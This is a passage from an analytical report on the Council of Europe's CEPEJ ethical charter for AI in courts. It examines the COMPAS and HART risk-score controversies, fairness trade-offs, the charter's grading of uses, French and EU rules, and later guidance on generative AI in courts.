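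CEPEJ's main text misstates ProPublica's finding, claiming that COMPAS rated Black people high risk twice as often as others. ProPublica grouped medium and high scores together, and 59 per cent of all Black defendants and 35 per cent of all white defendants had such scores, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio of nearly two applies only to defendants who did not reoffend, and it is more troubling because it concerns mistaken ratings. A footnote in CEPEJ's study reports the finding correctly. The main text also says the scores were produced at sentencing, although ProPublica used only pretrial scores.

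Northpointe replied that a given score meant much the same for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own table supports this, since 63 per cent of Black defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, as did 59 per cent of white defendants with such a score. CEPEJ's footnote misstates the reply as a claim that the two groups were equally represented among the people who reoffended and whom COMPAS had flagged. Among reoffenders, COMPAS had flagged 72 per cent of the Black defendants and 52 per cent of the white ones.

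*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in ProPublica's data. ProPublica had left out people it could not follow for two years, unless they had already reoffended. This raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1 per cent, when it should have been 36.2. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the false positive rates, so the finding on race still holds. But it makes COMPAS look worse, because with the lower reoffending rate and the same error rates, only about 52 per cent of the people with medium or high scores would have reoffended, instead of 61.

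### Why the error rates could not be equal

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR (false negative rate) the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The false positive rate, FPR, then follows from the other three:

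FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each. In one group 510 people reoffend and in the other 390, close to the 51 and 39 per cent for Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data. In both groups the score flags 60 per cent of the people who reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend.

In the group with 510 reoffenders, the score flags 306 of them. If they are 60 per cent of everyone it flags, it must also flag 204 of the 490 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 42 per cent. In the group with 390 reoffenders, it flags 234 of them and 156 of the 610 others, a false positive rate of 26 per cent. The score is equally reliable in both groups and flags the same share of reoffenders, but people who don't reoffend are much more likely to be flagged if they are in the group with more reoffending.

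A better formula would not remove this conflict unless it never flagged anyone wrongly. A court could set a higher cut-off for Black defendants to equalise the false positive rates, but the same label would then mean different risks depending on the defendant's race. Chouldechova treats the choice as a social and ethical one that depends on what a high score leads to. If it leads to a harsher penalty, the gap in false positive rates means harsher treatment for Black people who would not have reoffended, but if it leads to help, being flagged may be an advantage.

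In another footnote, CEPEJ attributes the racial gap to a "permissive" setting of the model that creates many false positives. A low cut-off raises the number of false positives, but it doesn't explain the gap. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the ratio between the groups' false positive rates rose from two to three.

The formula takes the reoffending rates as given, but there is reason to doubt them. ProPublica and Northpointe both used arrests to measure reoffending, rather than crimes committed. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a score can match the arrest records perfectly and still exaggerate how much crime Black people commit. This is the strongest form of the experts' warning that such tools may reproduce existing inequalities in the justice system.

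### Amateurs against the software

The experts also cite researchers at Dartmouth College to show that COMPAS adds nothing, claiming that people "without any criminal history" could reproduce exactly the same assessment by answering the questionnaire. This is wrong on nearly every point. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested people without expertise in criminal justice, whose own criminal records were irrelevant. The participants, hired online, read short descriptions of real Broward defendants, including their age, sex and criminal record, and guessed whether each would reoffend. They did not fill in the questionnaire. Their pooled guesses were right 67 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. This similar accuracy does not mean that they and COMPAS gave identical assessments.

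The result still reflected poorly on a commercial product with 137 questions, especially as Dressel and Farid matched its accuracy with a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions. But when Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), they got nearly the same result only under similar conditions. On three other datasets, the algorithms were more accurate than people. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn after each guess whether they had been right. Dressel and Farid's participants had received this feedback, which judges seldom get. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more detailed information. The evidence therefore supports a narrower criticism, that COMPAS is only moderately accurate and that much simpler formulas can equal it.

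### HART and its 98 per cent

Durham Constabulary, an English police force, and statisticians at the University of Cambridge built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) from records of about 104,000 occasions on which the force took someone into custody between 2008 and 2012. The tool consists of 509 decision trees, each of which uses facts such as a suspect's age, past offences and postcode to make one of three forecasts, and it gives the suspect the most common one. "High" means the suspect is expected to commit a serious offence within two years, "moderate" a less serious offence, and "low" no offence.

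CEPEJ's experts reported that HART's predictions were 98 per cent effective for low risk and 88 per cent for high risk. In May 2017, the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* had described the same figures as accuracy rates. The figures come from *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016), a master's thesis by Durham Police's head of criminal justice. Urwin ran the model on 14,882 custody events from 2013 and compared its forecasts with what the suspects did next.

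About 4,550 of the forecasts were "low", and a serious offence followed 108 of them, or 2.4 per cent. The 98 per cent figure is the share that no serious offence followed. But a "low" forecast means no offence of any kind, and by that definition 79 per cent were correct. Some 2,750 forecasts were "high", and no offence followed 332 of them, or 12 per cent. The 88 per cent figure is therefore the share followed by an offence of any kind. Since "high" means a serious offence, only 34 per cent of these forecasts were correct. Across all three categories, HART was right 62.8 per cent of the time.

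HART did separate suspects by risk, but its two headline figures, 98 and 88 per cent, are much less impressive when compared with the rates for all custody events. No serious offence followed in 88 per cent of all events, so a tool that rated everyone "low" would have scored 88 per cent on the measure for which HART scored 98. Some offence followed in 88 per cent of the events with a "high" forecast, compared with 60 per cent of all events.

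The designers made the model overestimate risk, accepting some false alarms, because the force regarded a missed serious offender as the worst possible error. The model still gave a "high" rating to only 53 per cent of the people who went on to commit serious offences, down from 73 per cent on the data used to build it.

HART's users were custody officers, who decide after an arrest whether to hold, release or charge a suspect. No judge used it, but the experts discuss it under tools used "during the criminal trial" and describe its forecasts as advice for the judge. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) write in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that a "moderate" forecast could make a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution. A suspect wrongly forecast as "high" could therefore lose that chance. In the 2013 data, about 1,490 of the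 "high" forecasts should have been "moderate", because only a less serious offence followed.

*UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* reports that Durham later changed the model because of concern that it discriminated against people from poorer areas. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that the force stopped using it in September 2020. Preliminary results from a two-year pilot had found it slightly more accurate overall than custody sergeants. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* gives the period of use as 2016 to 2021. The start date fits Urwin's thesis, which includes forecasts from the autumn of 2016, but the end date conflicts with Thompson's.

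### Do judges follow the scores?

CEPEJ's experts feared that judges would hesitate to go against a score. A judge who releases someone the software rated high risk takes more of the blame if that person commits another crime. The experts thought the pressure to follow the score would be greatest where judges have to win elections.

A 2011 law made Kentucky's elected trial judges consider risk scores when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the judges changed their practice at first, but then drifted back towards their old habits. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found something similar at sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but judges used the scores less over time. They were also often lenient with young defendants despite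 their high risk, because they regarded youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending.

The study with the strongest design is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw the result of the Public Safety Assessment only in randomly chosen cases. CEPEJ's experts mention this tool as a simpler alternative to COMPAS. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that following the score alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge made. The trial covered one county and one tool, but together with the evidence from Kentucky and Virginia it suggests that judges are more inclined to neglect the scores than to obey them, although the experts worried more about obedience.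 The cost and secrecy of a tool are hard to justify if it does not improve judges' decisions.

Custody officers in Durham were just as independent. They had to record their own forecasts alongside HART's, and in a sample of 888 cases they agreed with only about one in ten of its "high" ratings. They preferred "moderate", perhaps because it is the safest answer for an officer who fears being wrong in either direction.

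### Scores in Europe

The experts called HART the only predictive tool of its kind that they had identified in Europe, which was true only if they meant tools that use machine learning. Probation officers in England and Wales had used a statistical reoffending score since the late 1990s, and it informs the reports that judges read before sentencing. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch reported that the British justice ministry's Offender Assessment System, which includes this score, was profiling more than 1,300 people a day. The prison service in Catalonia has used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate inmates' risk of violence.

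CEPEJ put profiling individuals in criminal cases in its most restrictive category, and EU law now limits some kinds of crime prediction, but these older tools attracted far less attention than COMPAS. France has been more cautious. Gindre and Chambon report in *L'intelligence artificielle et l'administration de la justice* that the French authorities do not directly use AI for predictive policing. The gendarmerie tried two programs, PredVol and PAVED, that mapped where burglaries and vehicle crime were likely, and found that they mostly identified places its officers already knew about. Gindre and Chambon attribute France's reluctance partly to the American experience, including ProPublica's allegations about Broward County.

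## The four grades of use and their fate, 2018 to 2026

In Appendix II of the Charter, CEPEJ sorted eleven uses of AI, including risk scores for individuals, into four grades. The grades are advice, like the rest of the document, and each use comes with a short explanation.

| Grade | Use | CEPEJ's reason |
|---|---|---|
| To be encouraged | Case-law search | Machine learning can improve on keyword search and link judgments to statutes, treaties and legal theory |
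| To be encouraged | Access to law | Chatbots can guide people to legal sources and templates can help them draft documents, as long as human help remains |
| To be encouraged | Management statistics | Data on a court's activity can help forecast its staff and budget needs, if judges help to interpret them |
| Possible, with considerable methodological precautions | Scales in certain civil disputes | An average means little unless the analyst knows what caused the awards and has chosen a suitable sample |
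| Possible, with considerable methodological precautions | Support for settlement | Software that estimates chances or amounts is neither impartial nor reliable, so a mediator or lawyer should take part |
| Possible, with considerable methodological precautions | Online dispute resolution | Users must know whether a program decides and that the platform is not a court, and real courts should be able to review the result |
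| Possible, with considerable methodological precautions | Crime mapping | Police find more crime where the software sends them, which then seems to confirm the forecast |
| Only after further scientific studies | Judge profiling | The figures reveal more about a court's circumstances than about a judge's bias |
| Only after further scientific studies | Anticipating decisions | Word frequencies do not identify the reasons for a decision, and a change in the law sends the model back to the start |
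| With the most extreme reservations | Profiling individuals in criminal matters | It discriminates, treats people's conduct as fixed and conflicts with rehabilitation |
| With the most extreme reservations | Norms drawn from the mass of past decisions | Large numbers of judgments cannot add to the law or replace it, and pressure to conform threatens judges' independence |

### Overlaps and exceptions

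CEPEJ places outcome forecasting in two grades. It considers forecasting possible with precautions in settlement, where insurers use predictive software to estimate a customer's chances and steer weak cases away from court. Forecasting to anticipate court decisions, however, has to wait for further studies. CEPEJ objects to the quality of the forecasts, which is the same whether a court or an insurer uses them. The two grades are therefore hard to reconcile, even though the introduction to Appendix II asks for research before large-scale use "in the public sphere" and insurers are private. A forecast too weak for a court is also a weak reason to tell an accident victim to give up a claim. The victim may even be worse off than a judge, who can at least check the forecast against the case file.

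The title of the strictest grade still allows a use to be considered, however reluctantly. But CEPEJ writes that one use in this grade, norms drawn from the mass of past decisions, "should be rejected", so these norms really form a fifth grade. They are also hard to separate from scales, which CEPEJ allows with precautions, because both show a judge what colleagues have awarded. According to CEPEJ, a scale rests on a selected sample and leaves the judge free, while a norm is based on everyone's decisions and is supposed to determine the next one. In practice, the same table could be a guide in one court and a norm in another, depending on what happens to judges who depart from it.

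Two entries contain exceptions to their own grade. CEPEJ would encourage detailed statistics on a judge's work if they were purely informative and only that judge could use them. In criminal matters, it accepts software that collects information for probation services and warns that "any other use" is prone to bias. Yet the introduction to the same appendix suggests that algorithms could match offenders' personalities to the community service available. This is profiling under the Charter's own glossary, which defines the term to include analysing a person's behaviour and attitudes.

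The explanation for the strict grade on criminal profiling also contains a factual error. CEPEJ claims that COMPAS and HART counted against African-American defendants and so unfairly lengthened their sentences. HART was an English police tool, and ProPublica's figures on COMPAS were not about sentences. The objections about secrecy and the purpose of punishment don't depend on this claim.

### France makes judge profiling a crime

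Less than four months after CEPEJ adopted the Charter, France restricted one of these uses much more tightly than the Charter had. Article 33 of its justice reform law of 23 March 2019 forbids reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €300,000.

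CEPEJ's experts had proposed a milder measure, which would keep professionals' names out of the raw databases that anyone can download but leave information such as the composition of a panel accessible. France instead left judges' names in published decisions, unless disclosure would endanger the safety or privacy of the judges or people close to them, and punished certain uses of the names. A ban on use is harder to enforce than removing data, since the authorities first have to find out what a firm has calculated, but it lets the public see who judged a case.

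The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, had upheld the ban two days earlier in decision 2019-778 DC. It accepted parliament's aim of preventing profiles of judges that could lead to pressure on them or to litigants choosing courts strategically. It also found that the ban neither created an unjustified distinction between litigants nor upset the balance between the parties.

CEPEJ's experts mainly argued that such statistics reveal little about a judge's bias. The Constitutional Council was instead concerned with what people would do with them, and that danger exists even if the statistics are accurate. An accurate profile would in fact give a litigant more reason than a useless one to look for a favourable court.

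The ban covers good research as well as bad. It has no exception for academics, so a French version of the Groningen experiment with judges' surnames could expose the researchers to prosecution. It also has no exception for statistics meant only for the judge concerned. A commercial product that let judges compare their own awards with the average, as the volunteers did in the 2017 trial, would probably break the law, although CEPEJ thought such private use could be encouraged. The Constitutional Council did not cite the Charter, and since the ban and the Charter disagree on these points, their closeness in time is weak evidence that one inspired the other.

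### DataJust as a test of scales

The French justice ministry then tried to build a compensation scale with an algorithm. A decree of 27 March 2020 authorised it to spend two years developing DataJust, using appeal decisions on bodily injury that the civil and administrative courts issued between 2017 and 2019. The program was to extract the amounts that victims claimed, the parties offered and the courts awarded, along with details of the injuries. The ministry wanted a reference table that would inform victims and judges and encourage settlements.

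This was close to what CEPEJ had advised against. Its experts wanted anyone compiling a scale to start with a relevant sample, collected for example through surveys, and warned against "mass processing of the entire dispute". Appeal decisions are an unusual sample because they leave out victims who settle with the insurer or accept the first judgment. If appealed cases tend to involve more serious injuries or more disputed facts, an average from them will mislead someone with an ordinary claim, however accurately the software reads the judgments.

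Critics challenged the decree before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, which upheld it at the end of December 2021. But in January 2022 the trade publication Acteurs publics reported that the ministry had given up the project because of the subject's complexity and the resources a reliable product would need.

DataJust partly supports CEPEJ's caution about scales. It had legal authority, official data and a well-defined subject, but still did not produce a usable table. However, no figures on its accuracy are known, so its failure may reflect the resources needed to label thousands of judgments more than any limit of statistical methods. Judges also already used a reference guide for bodily injury, which reduced the benefit of finishing the project.

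### From grades to risk management

CEPEJ's later instruments build on the Charter's five principles, and there is no known revision of the four grades. At its December 2023 plenary, CEPEJ adopted guidelines on online alternative dispute resolution, listed on the Council of Europe's *Cyberjustice and AI* page, and a questionnaire for court managers who are buying or building AI. It revised the questionnaire in June 2025 as the *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter*.

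The questionnaire has 29 questions and covers 14 risks. It now lists judge profiling together with "forum shopping", the search for a court that is statistically favourable to a claim, which also worried the French Constitutional Council. Question 5 asks whether a system could make such profiling easier. A manager who answers yes must indicate a remedy, such as anonymising the judge's data or removing search criteria. On some other questions, including whether the problem to be solved is clearly defined, a manager who gives the wrong answer is advised to reconsider the whole system. The profiling question carries no such advice, so CEPEJ now treats profiling as manageable, whereas in 2018 it wanted to postpone this use until scientists had studied it further.

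The questionnaire also lists "prediction of litigation outcomes" as a field of application without comment, although the 2018 experts had objected to the word "predictive".

The change is clearer in CEPEJ's *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board (AIAB), a small group of experts that CEPEJ created in 2022, wrote the paper for a consultation with the French Court of Cassation in December 2024 and published it the following month. The board lists estimating the chances of success as an advantage of AI for litigants, because it could lead to better-informed decisions and fewer unnecessary lawsuits. It doesn't discuss the accuracy of these estimates, which was the concern behind the cautious grade.

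The board even raises the possibility of automating first-instance decisions in standardised matters, where the facts usually allow only one reading, the stakes are low and purely financial, and the parties can appeal. It sees value in using expert systems for these cases because their results are explainable. The 2018 study had dismissed expert systems as unmanageable once they had too many rules, but a simple claim for an unpaid bill may need only a few. The right to appeal is a limited safeguard here, because people seldom appeal over small sums.

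The questionnaire has been tested mainly on low-risk projects rather than these difficult uses. The board reports that four jurisdictions, including the supreme courts of France, Italy, Spain and Estonia, began a pilot in September 2024, mainly on transcribing hearings, removing names from judgments and sending cases to the right chamber. The pilot can show whether managers understand the questions, but it is poor evidence on whether they would stop a harmful system.

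The Court of Cassation published a report, *Cour de cassation et intelligence artificielle*, in April 2025. Its working group judged possible uses by ethical, legal, functional, technical and economic criteria, and gave much of its attention to practical help with the court's files, such as finding related appeals and searching for precedents. Most of these uses fall under case-law search, which CEPEJ had encouraged. The court consulted the advisory board, and the exchange is documented, but this doesn't establish that the grades determined the court's choices.

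### Generative AI and the order of adoption

Appendix II has no entry for software that drafts judgments. In 2018 this gap mattered little, but large language models have since made drafting and summarising the most obvious uses of AI in a court. CEPEJ covered these uses in an information note in February 2024 and at greater length in its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts*, adopted on 4 and 5 December 2025.

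The guidelines arrange uses in phases, and a court should move on only after evaluating what it has already done:

- first, administration: extracting names and dates from documents, planning workloads, answering simple questions about procedure;
- then routine drafting, minutes of hearings, and comparisons of the claim with the defence;
- last, finding relevant case law, summarising judgments and, in highly standardised procedures, proposing draft decisions for a judge to check.

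Case-law research was among the uses that CEPEJ encouraged most in 2018, but it is now in the last phase because the technology has changed. A poor search engine returns irrelevant judgments, as the judges in the 2017 trial found, but a language model can invent them. Legal research also affects the decision more directly than extracting a date does, so a mistake can do more harm.

CEPEJ wants courts to begin with pilots in simple matters, such as payment orders, small claims and standard fines, where all the evidence is in documents. It advises against entrusting generative AI with new questions of interpretation, constitutional review or the assessment of evidence at trial. In cases involving fundamental rights, minors or imprisonment, the software should give only technical support.

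As a safeguard, CEPEJ suggests that systems used in decisions on liberty should "promote alternatives to imprisonment", which fits badly with this caution. Rehabilitation may be a good reason to prefer those alternatives, but a program that favours one result is not neutral, and CEPEJ asks for neutrality in the same guidelines.

The rule on departing from the software is much better. Judges need not follow its suggestions or give specific reasons for rejecting them, and they should be able to switch the suggestions off. This addresses the fear that led CEPEJ to reject norms drawn from the mass of decisions, because an average most easily becomes a norm when judges can follow it without extra work but must write another paragraph to depart from it. The rule cannot remove the informal pressure on a judge who knows what colleagues usually award.

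### What courts report using

For the guidelines, CEPEJ surveyed its members' justice systems in October 2025. Of the 33 states that replied, 46 per cent confirmed that their courts used generative AI, mostly for summaries and editorial help. None mentioned using it to estimate outcomes numerically. The survey didn't cover insurers or law firms, the usual customers for predictive software, and an older forecasting program would not count as generative AI.

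CEPEJ's public catalogue of tools listed 125 systems in January 2025 and 176 by the time CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) was adopted that June. Of the 51 added in 2025, 33 offered decision support, 25 offered information or assistance, and only two predicted outcomes (a tool can belong to more than one group). The catalogue relies mainly on submissions from national contacts, so these figures show how many tools were reported, not how often they are used.

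One of the two is a Bulgarian model that also drafts judicial documents and looks for inconsistent decisions. Its developers trained it on anonymised judgments selected by judges, which follows CEPEJ's advice on samples and on involving the profession. But its drafts rely on binding case law and on decisions picked by appellate and cassation judges, and its stated aim is greater consistency. It could be a search tool, a forecasting tool or the beginning of the norm that CEPEJ rejected, depending on how freely lower judges can ignore a draft.

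"Decision support" is just as broad. It includes summarising texts as well as calculating scales for compensation and sentencing. In 2018 CEPEJ had accepted scales only for certain civil disputes. CEPEJ does not report how many of the 33 tools calculate sentences, so the total is little help in judging whether courts have gone beyond the uses it accepted.

CEPEJ also concedes that countries have no systematic way to collect data on the effects of these tools, and that there is no evidence so far that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. In 2018 the experts had asked for rigorous evaluation before wider use, but practice has not followed their advice. According to the abridged report of CEPEJ's *46th plenary meeting* (2026), members encouraged the creation of an observatory on AI in justice, which may need extra money from member states.

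### The grades and the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and some of its rules cover uses that the Charter grades. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, where that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

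The 2026 CEPEJ report describes this as a prohibition on "crime prediction systems", which is too broad because it leaves out the word "solely". The ban would cover a program that flags a man as a future burglar because of his address, debts and age. It probably would not cover a reoffending score that uses a convicted person's criminal record and is followed by a human assessment. The Act lists certain risk assessments by or for law enforcement authorities as high-risk when they do not rely solely on profiling, so authorities may use them under conditions. Software that maps burglaries by district without assessing individuals is outside the ban, and CEPEJ likewise put crime mapping in a milder grade than individual profiling.

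The main rule for courts is in Annex III, which classifies as high-risk any AI system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and public bodies must assess their effect on fundamental rights before deploying them. The Act allows exceptions for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, so a simple search engine may be exempt from these duties.

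CEPEJ graded uses by task, encouraging case-law search and treating forecasting as doubtful, whereas the Act's high-risk category for courts depends on who uses the system and for what. A research assistant for judges can therefore be high-risk, while a forecasting program that an insurer uses to decide whether to contest a claim falls outside the category. Someone whose insurer relies on a bad forecast gets no protection from this part of the Act, even though CEPEJ had called such forecasts unreliable. The Act also has no equivalent of the special French rule on profiling judges.

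CEPEJ stresses in its guidelines that the Act permits high-risk systems if they meet strict requirements. Those requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The amendment entered into force in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Courts in the EU can thus keep introducing research and drafting tools for more than a year before the main safeguards apply. The Act does not apply in the United Kingdom.

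### New guidance from judges

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales has set its own limits on AI. Its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which was on its website in October 2026, covers current uses, governance and safeguards. Sir Colin Birss, who heads the Business and Property Division, issued it. The statement allows AI to support the work of the courts but not to replace judicial decision-making, according to *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* in Scottish Legal News. This agrees with the Charter's principle of user control, but it isn't evidence of the Charter's influence, because the rule that judges must decide is so widely accepted.

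Another set of European standards followed in November. The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), a Council of Europe body, was due to adopt an opinion on AI at its plenary of 23 to 25 November, according to the Council of Europe's *Second meeting of the Working Group to draft the CCJE Opinion*. Pușcaș (2026) reported new standards on 30 November in *Ce se întâmplă dacă judecătorul îți soluționează dosarul cu ajutorul inteligenței artificiale*, and these are very probably that opinion.

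They sort uses of AI in courts into three categories and treat drafting judgments and their reasons as a high-risk activity. Only the judicial authority should approve tools, judges should be free to refuse them, and those who use unauthorised ones could face disciplinary action. The disciplinary rule is a response to "shadow AI", the unapproved use of public commercial tools inside courts, which CEPEJ had raised as a problem in June. None of the four grades of 2018 addressed it, because the experts were thinking of software that a ministry or a company would have to install, whereas a judge can now open a chatbot on a phone.
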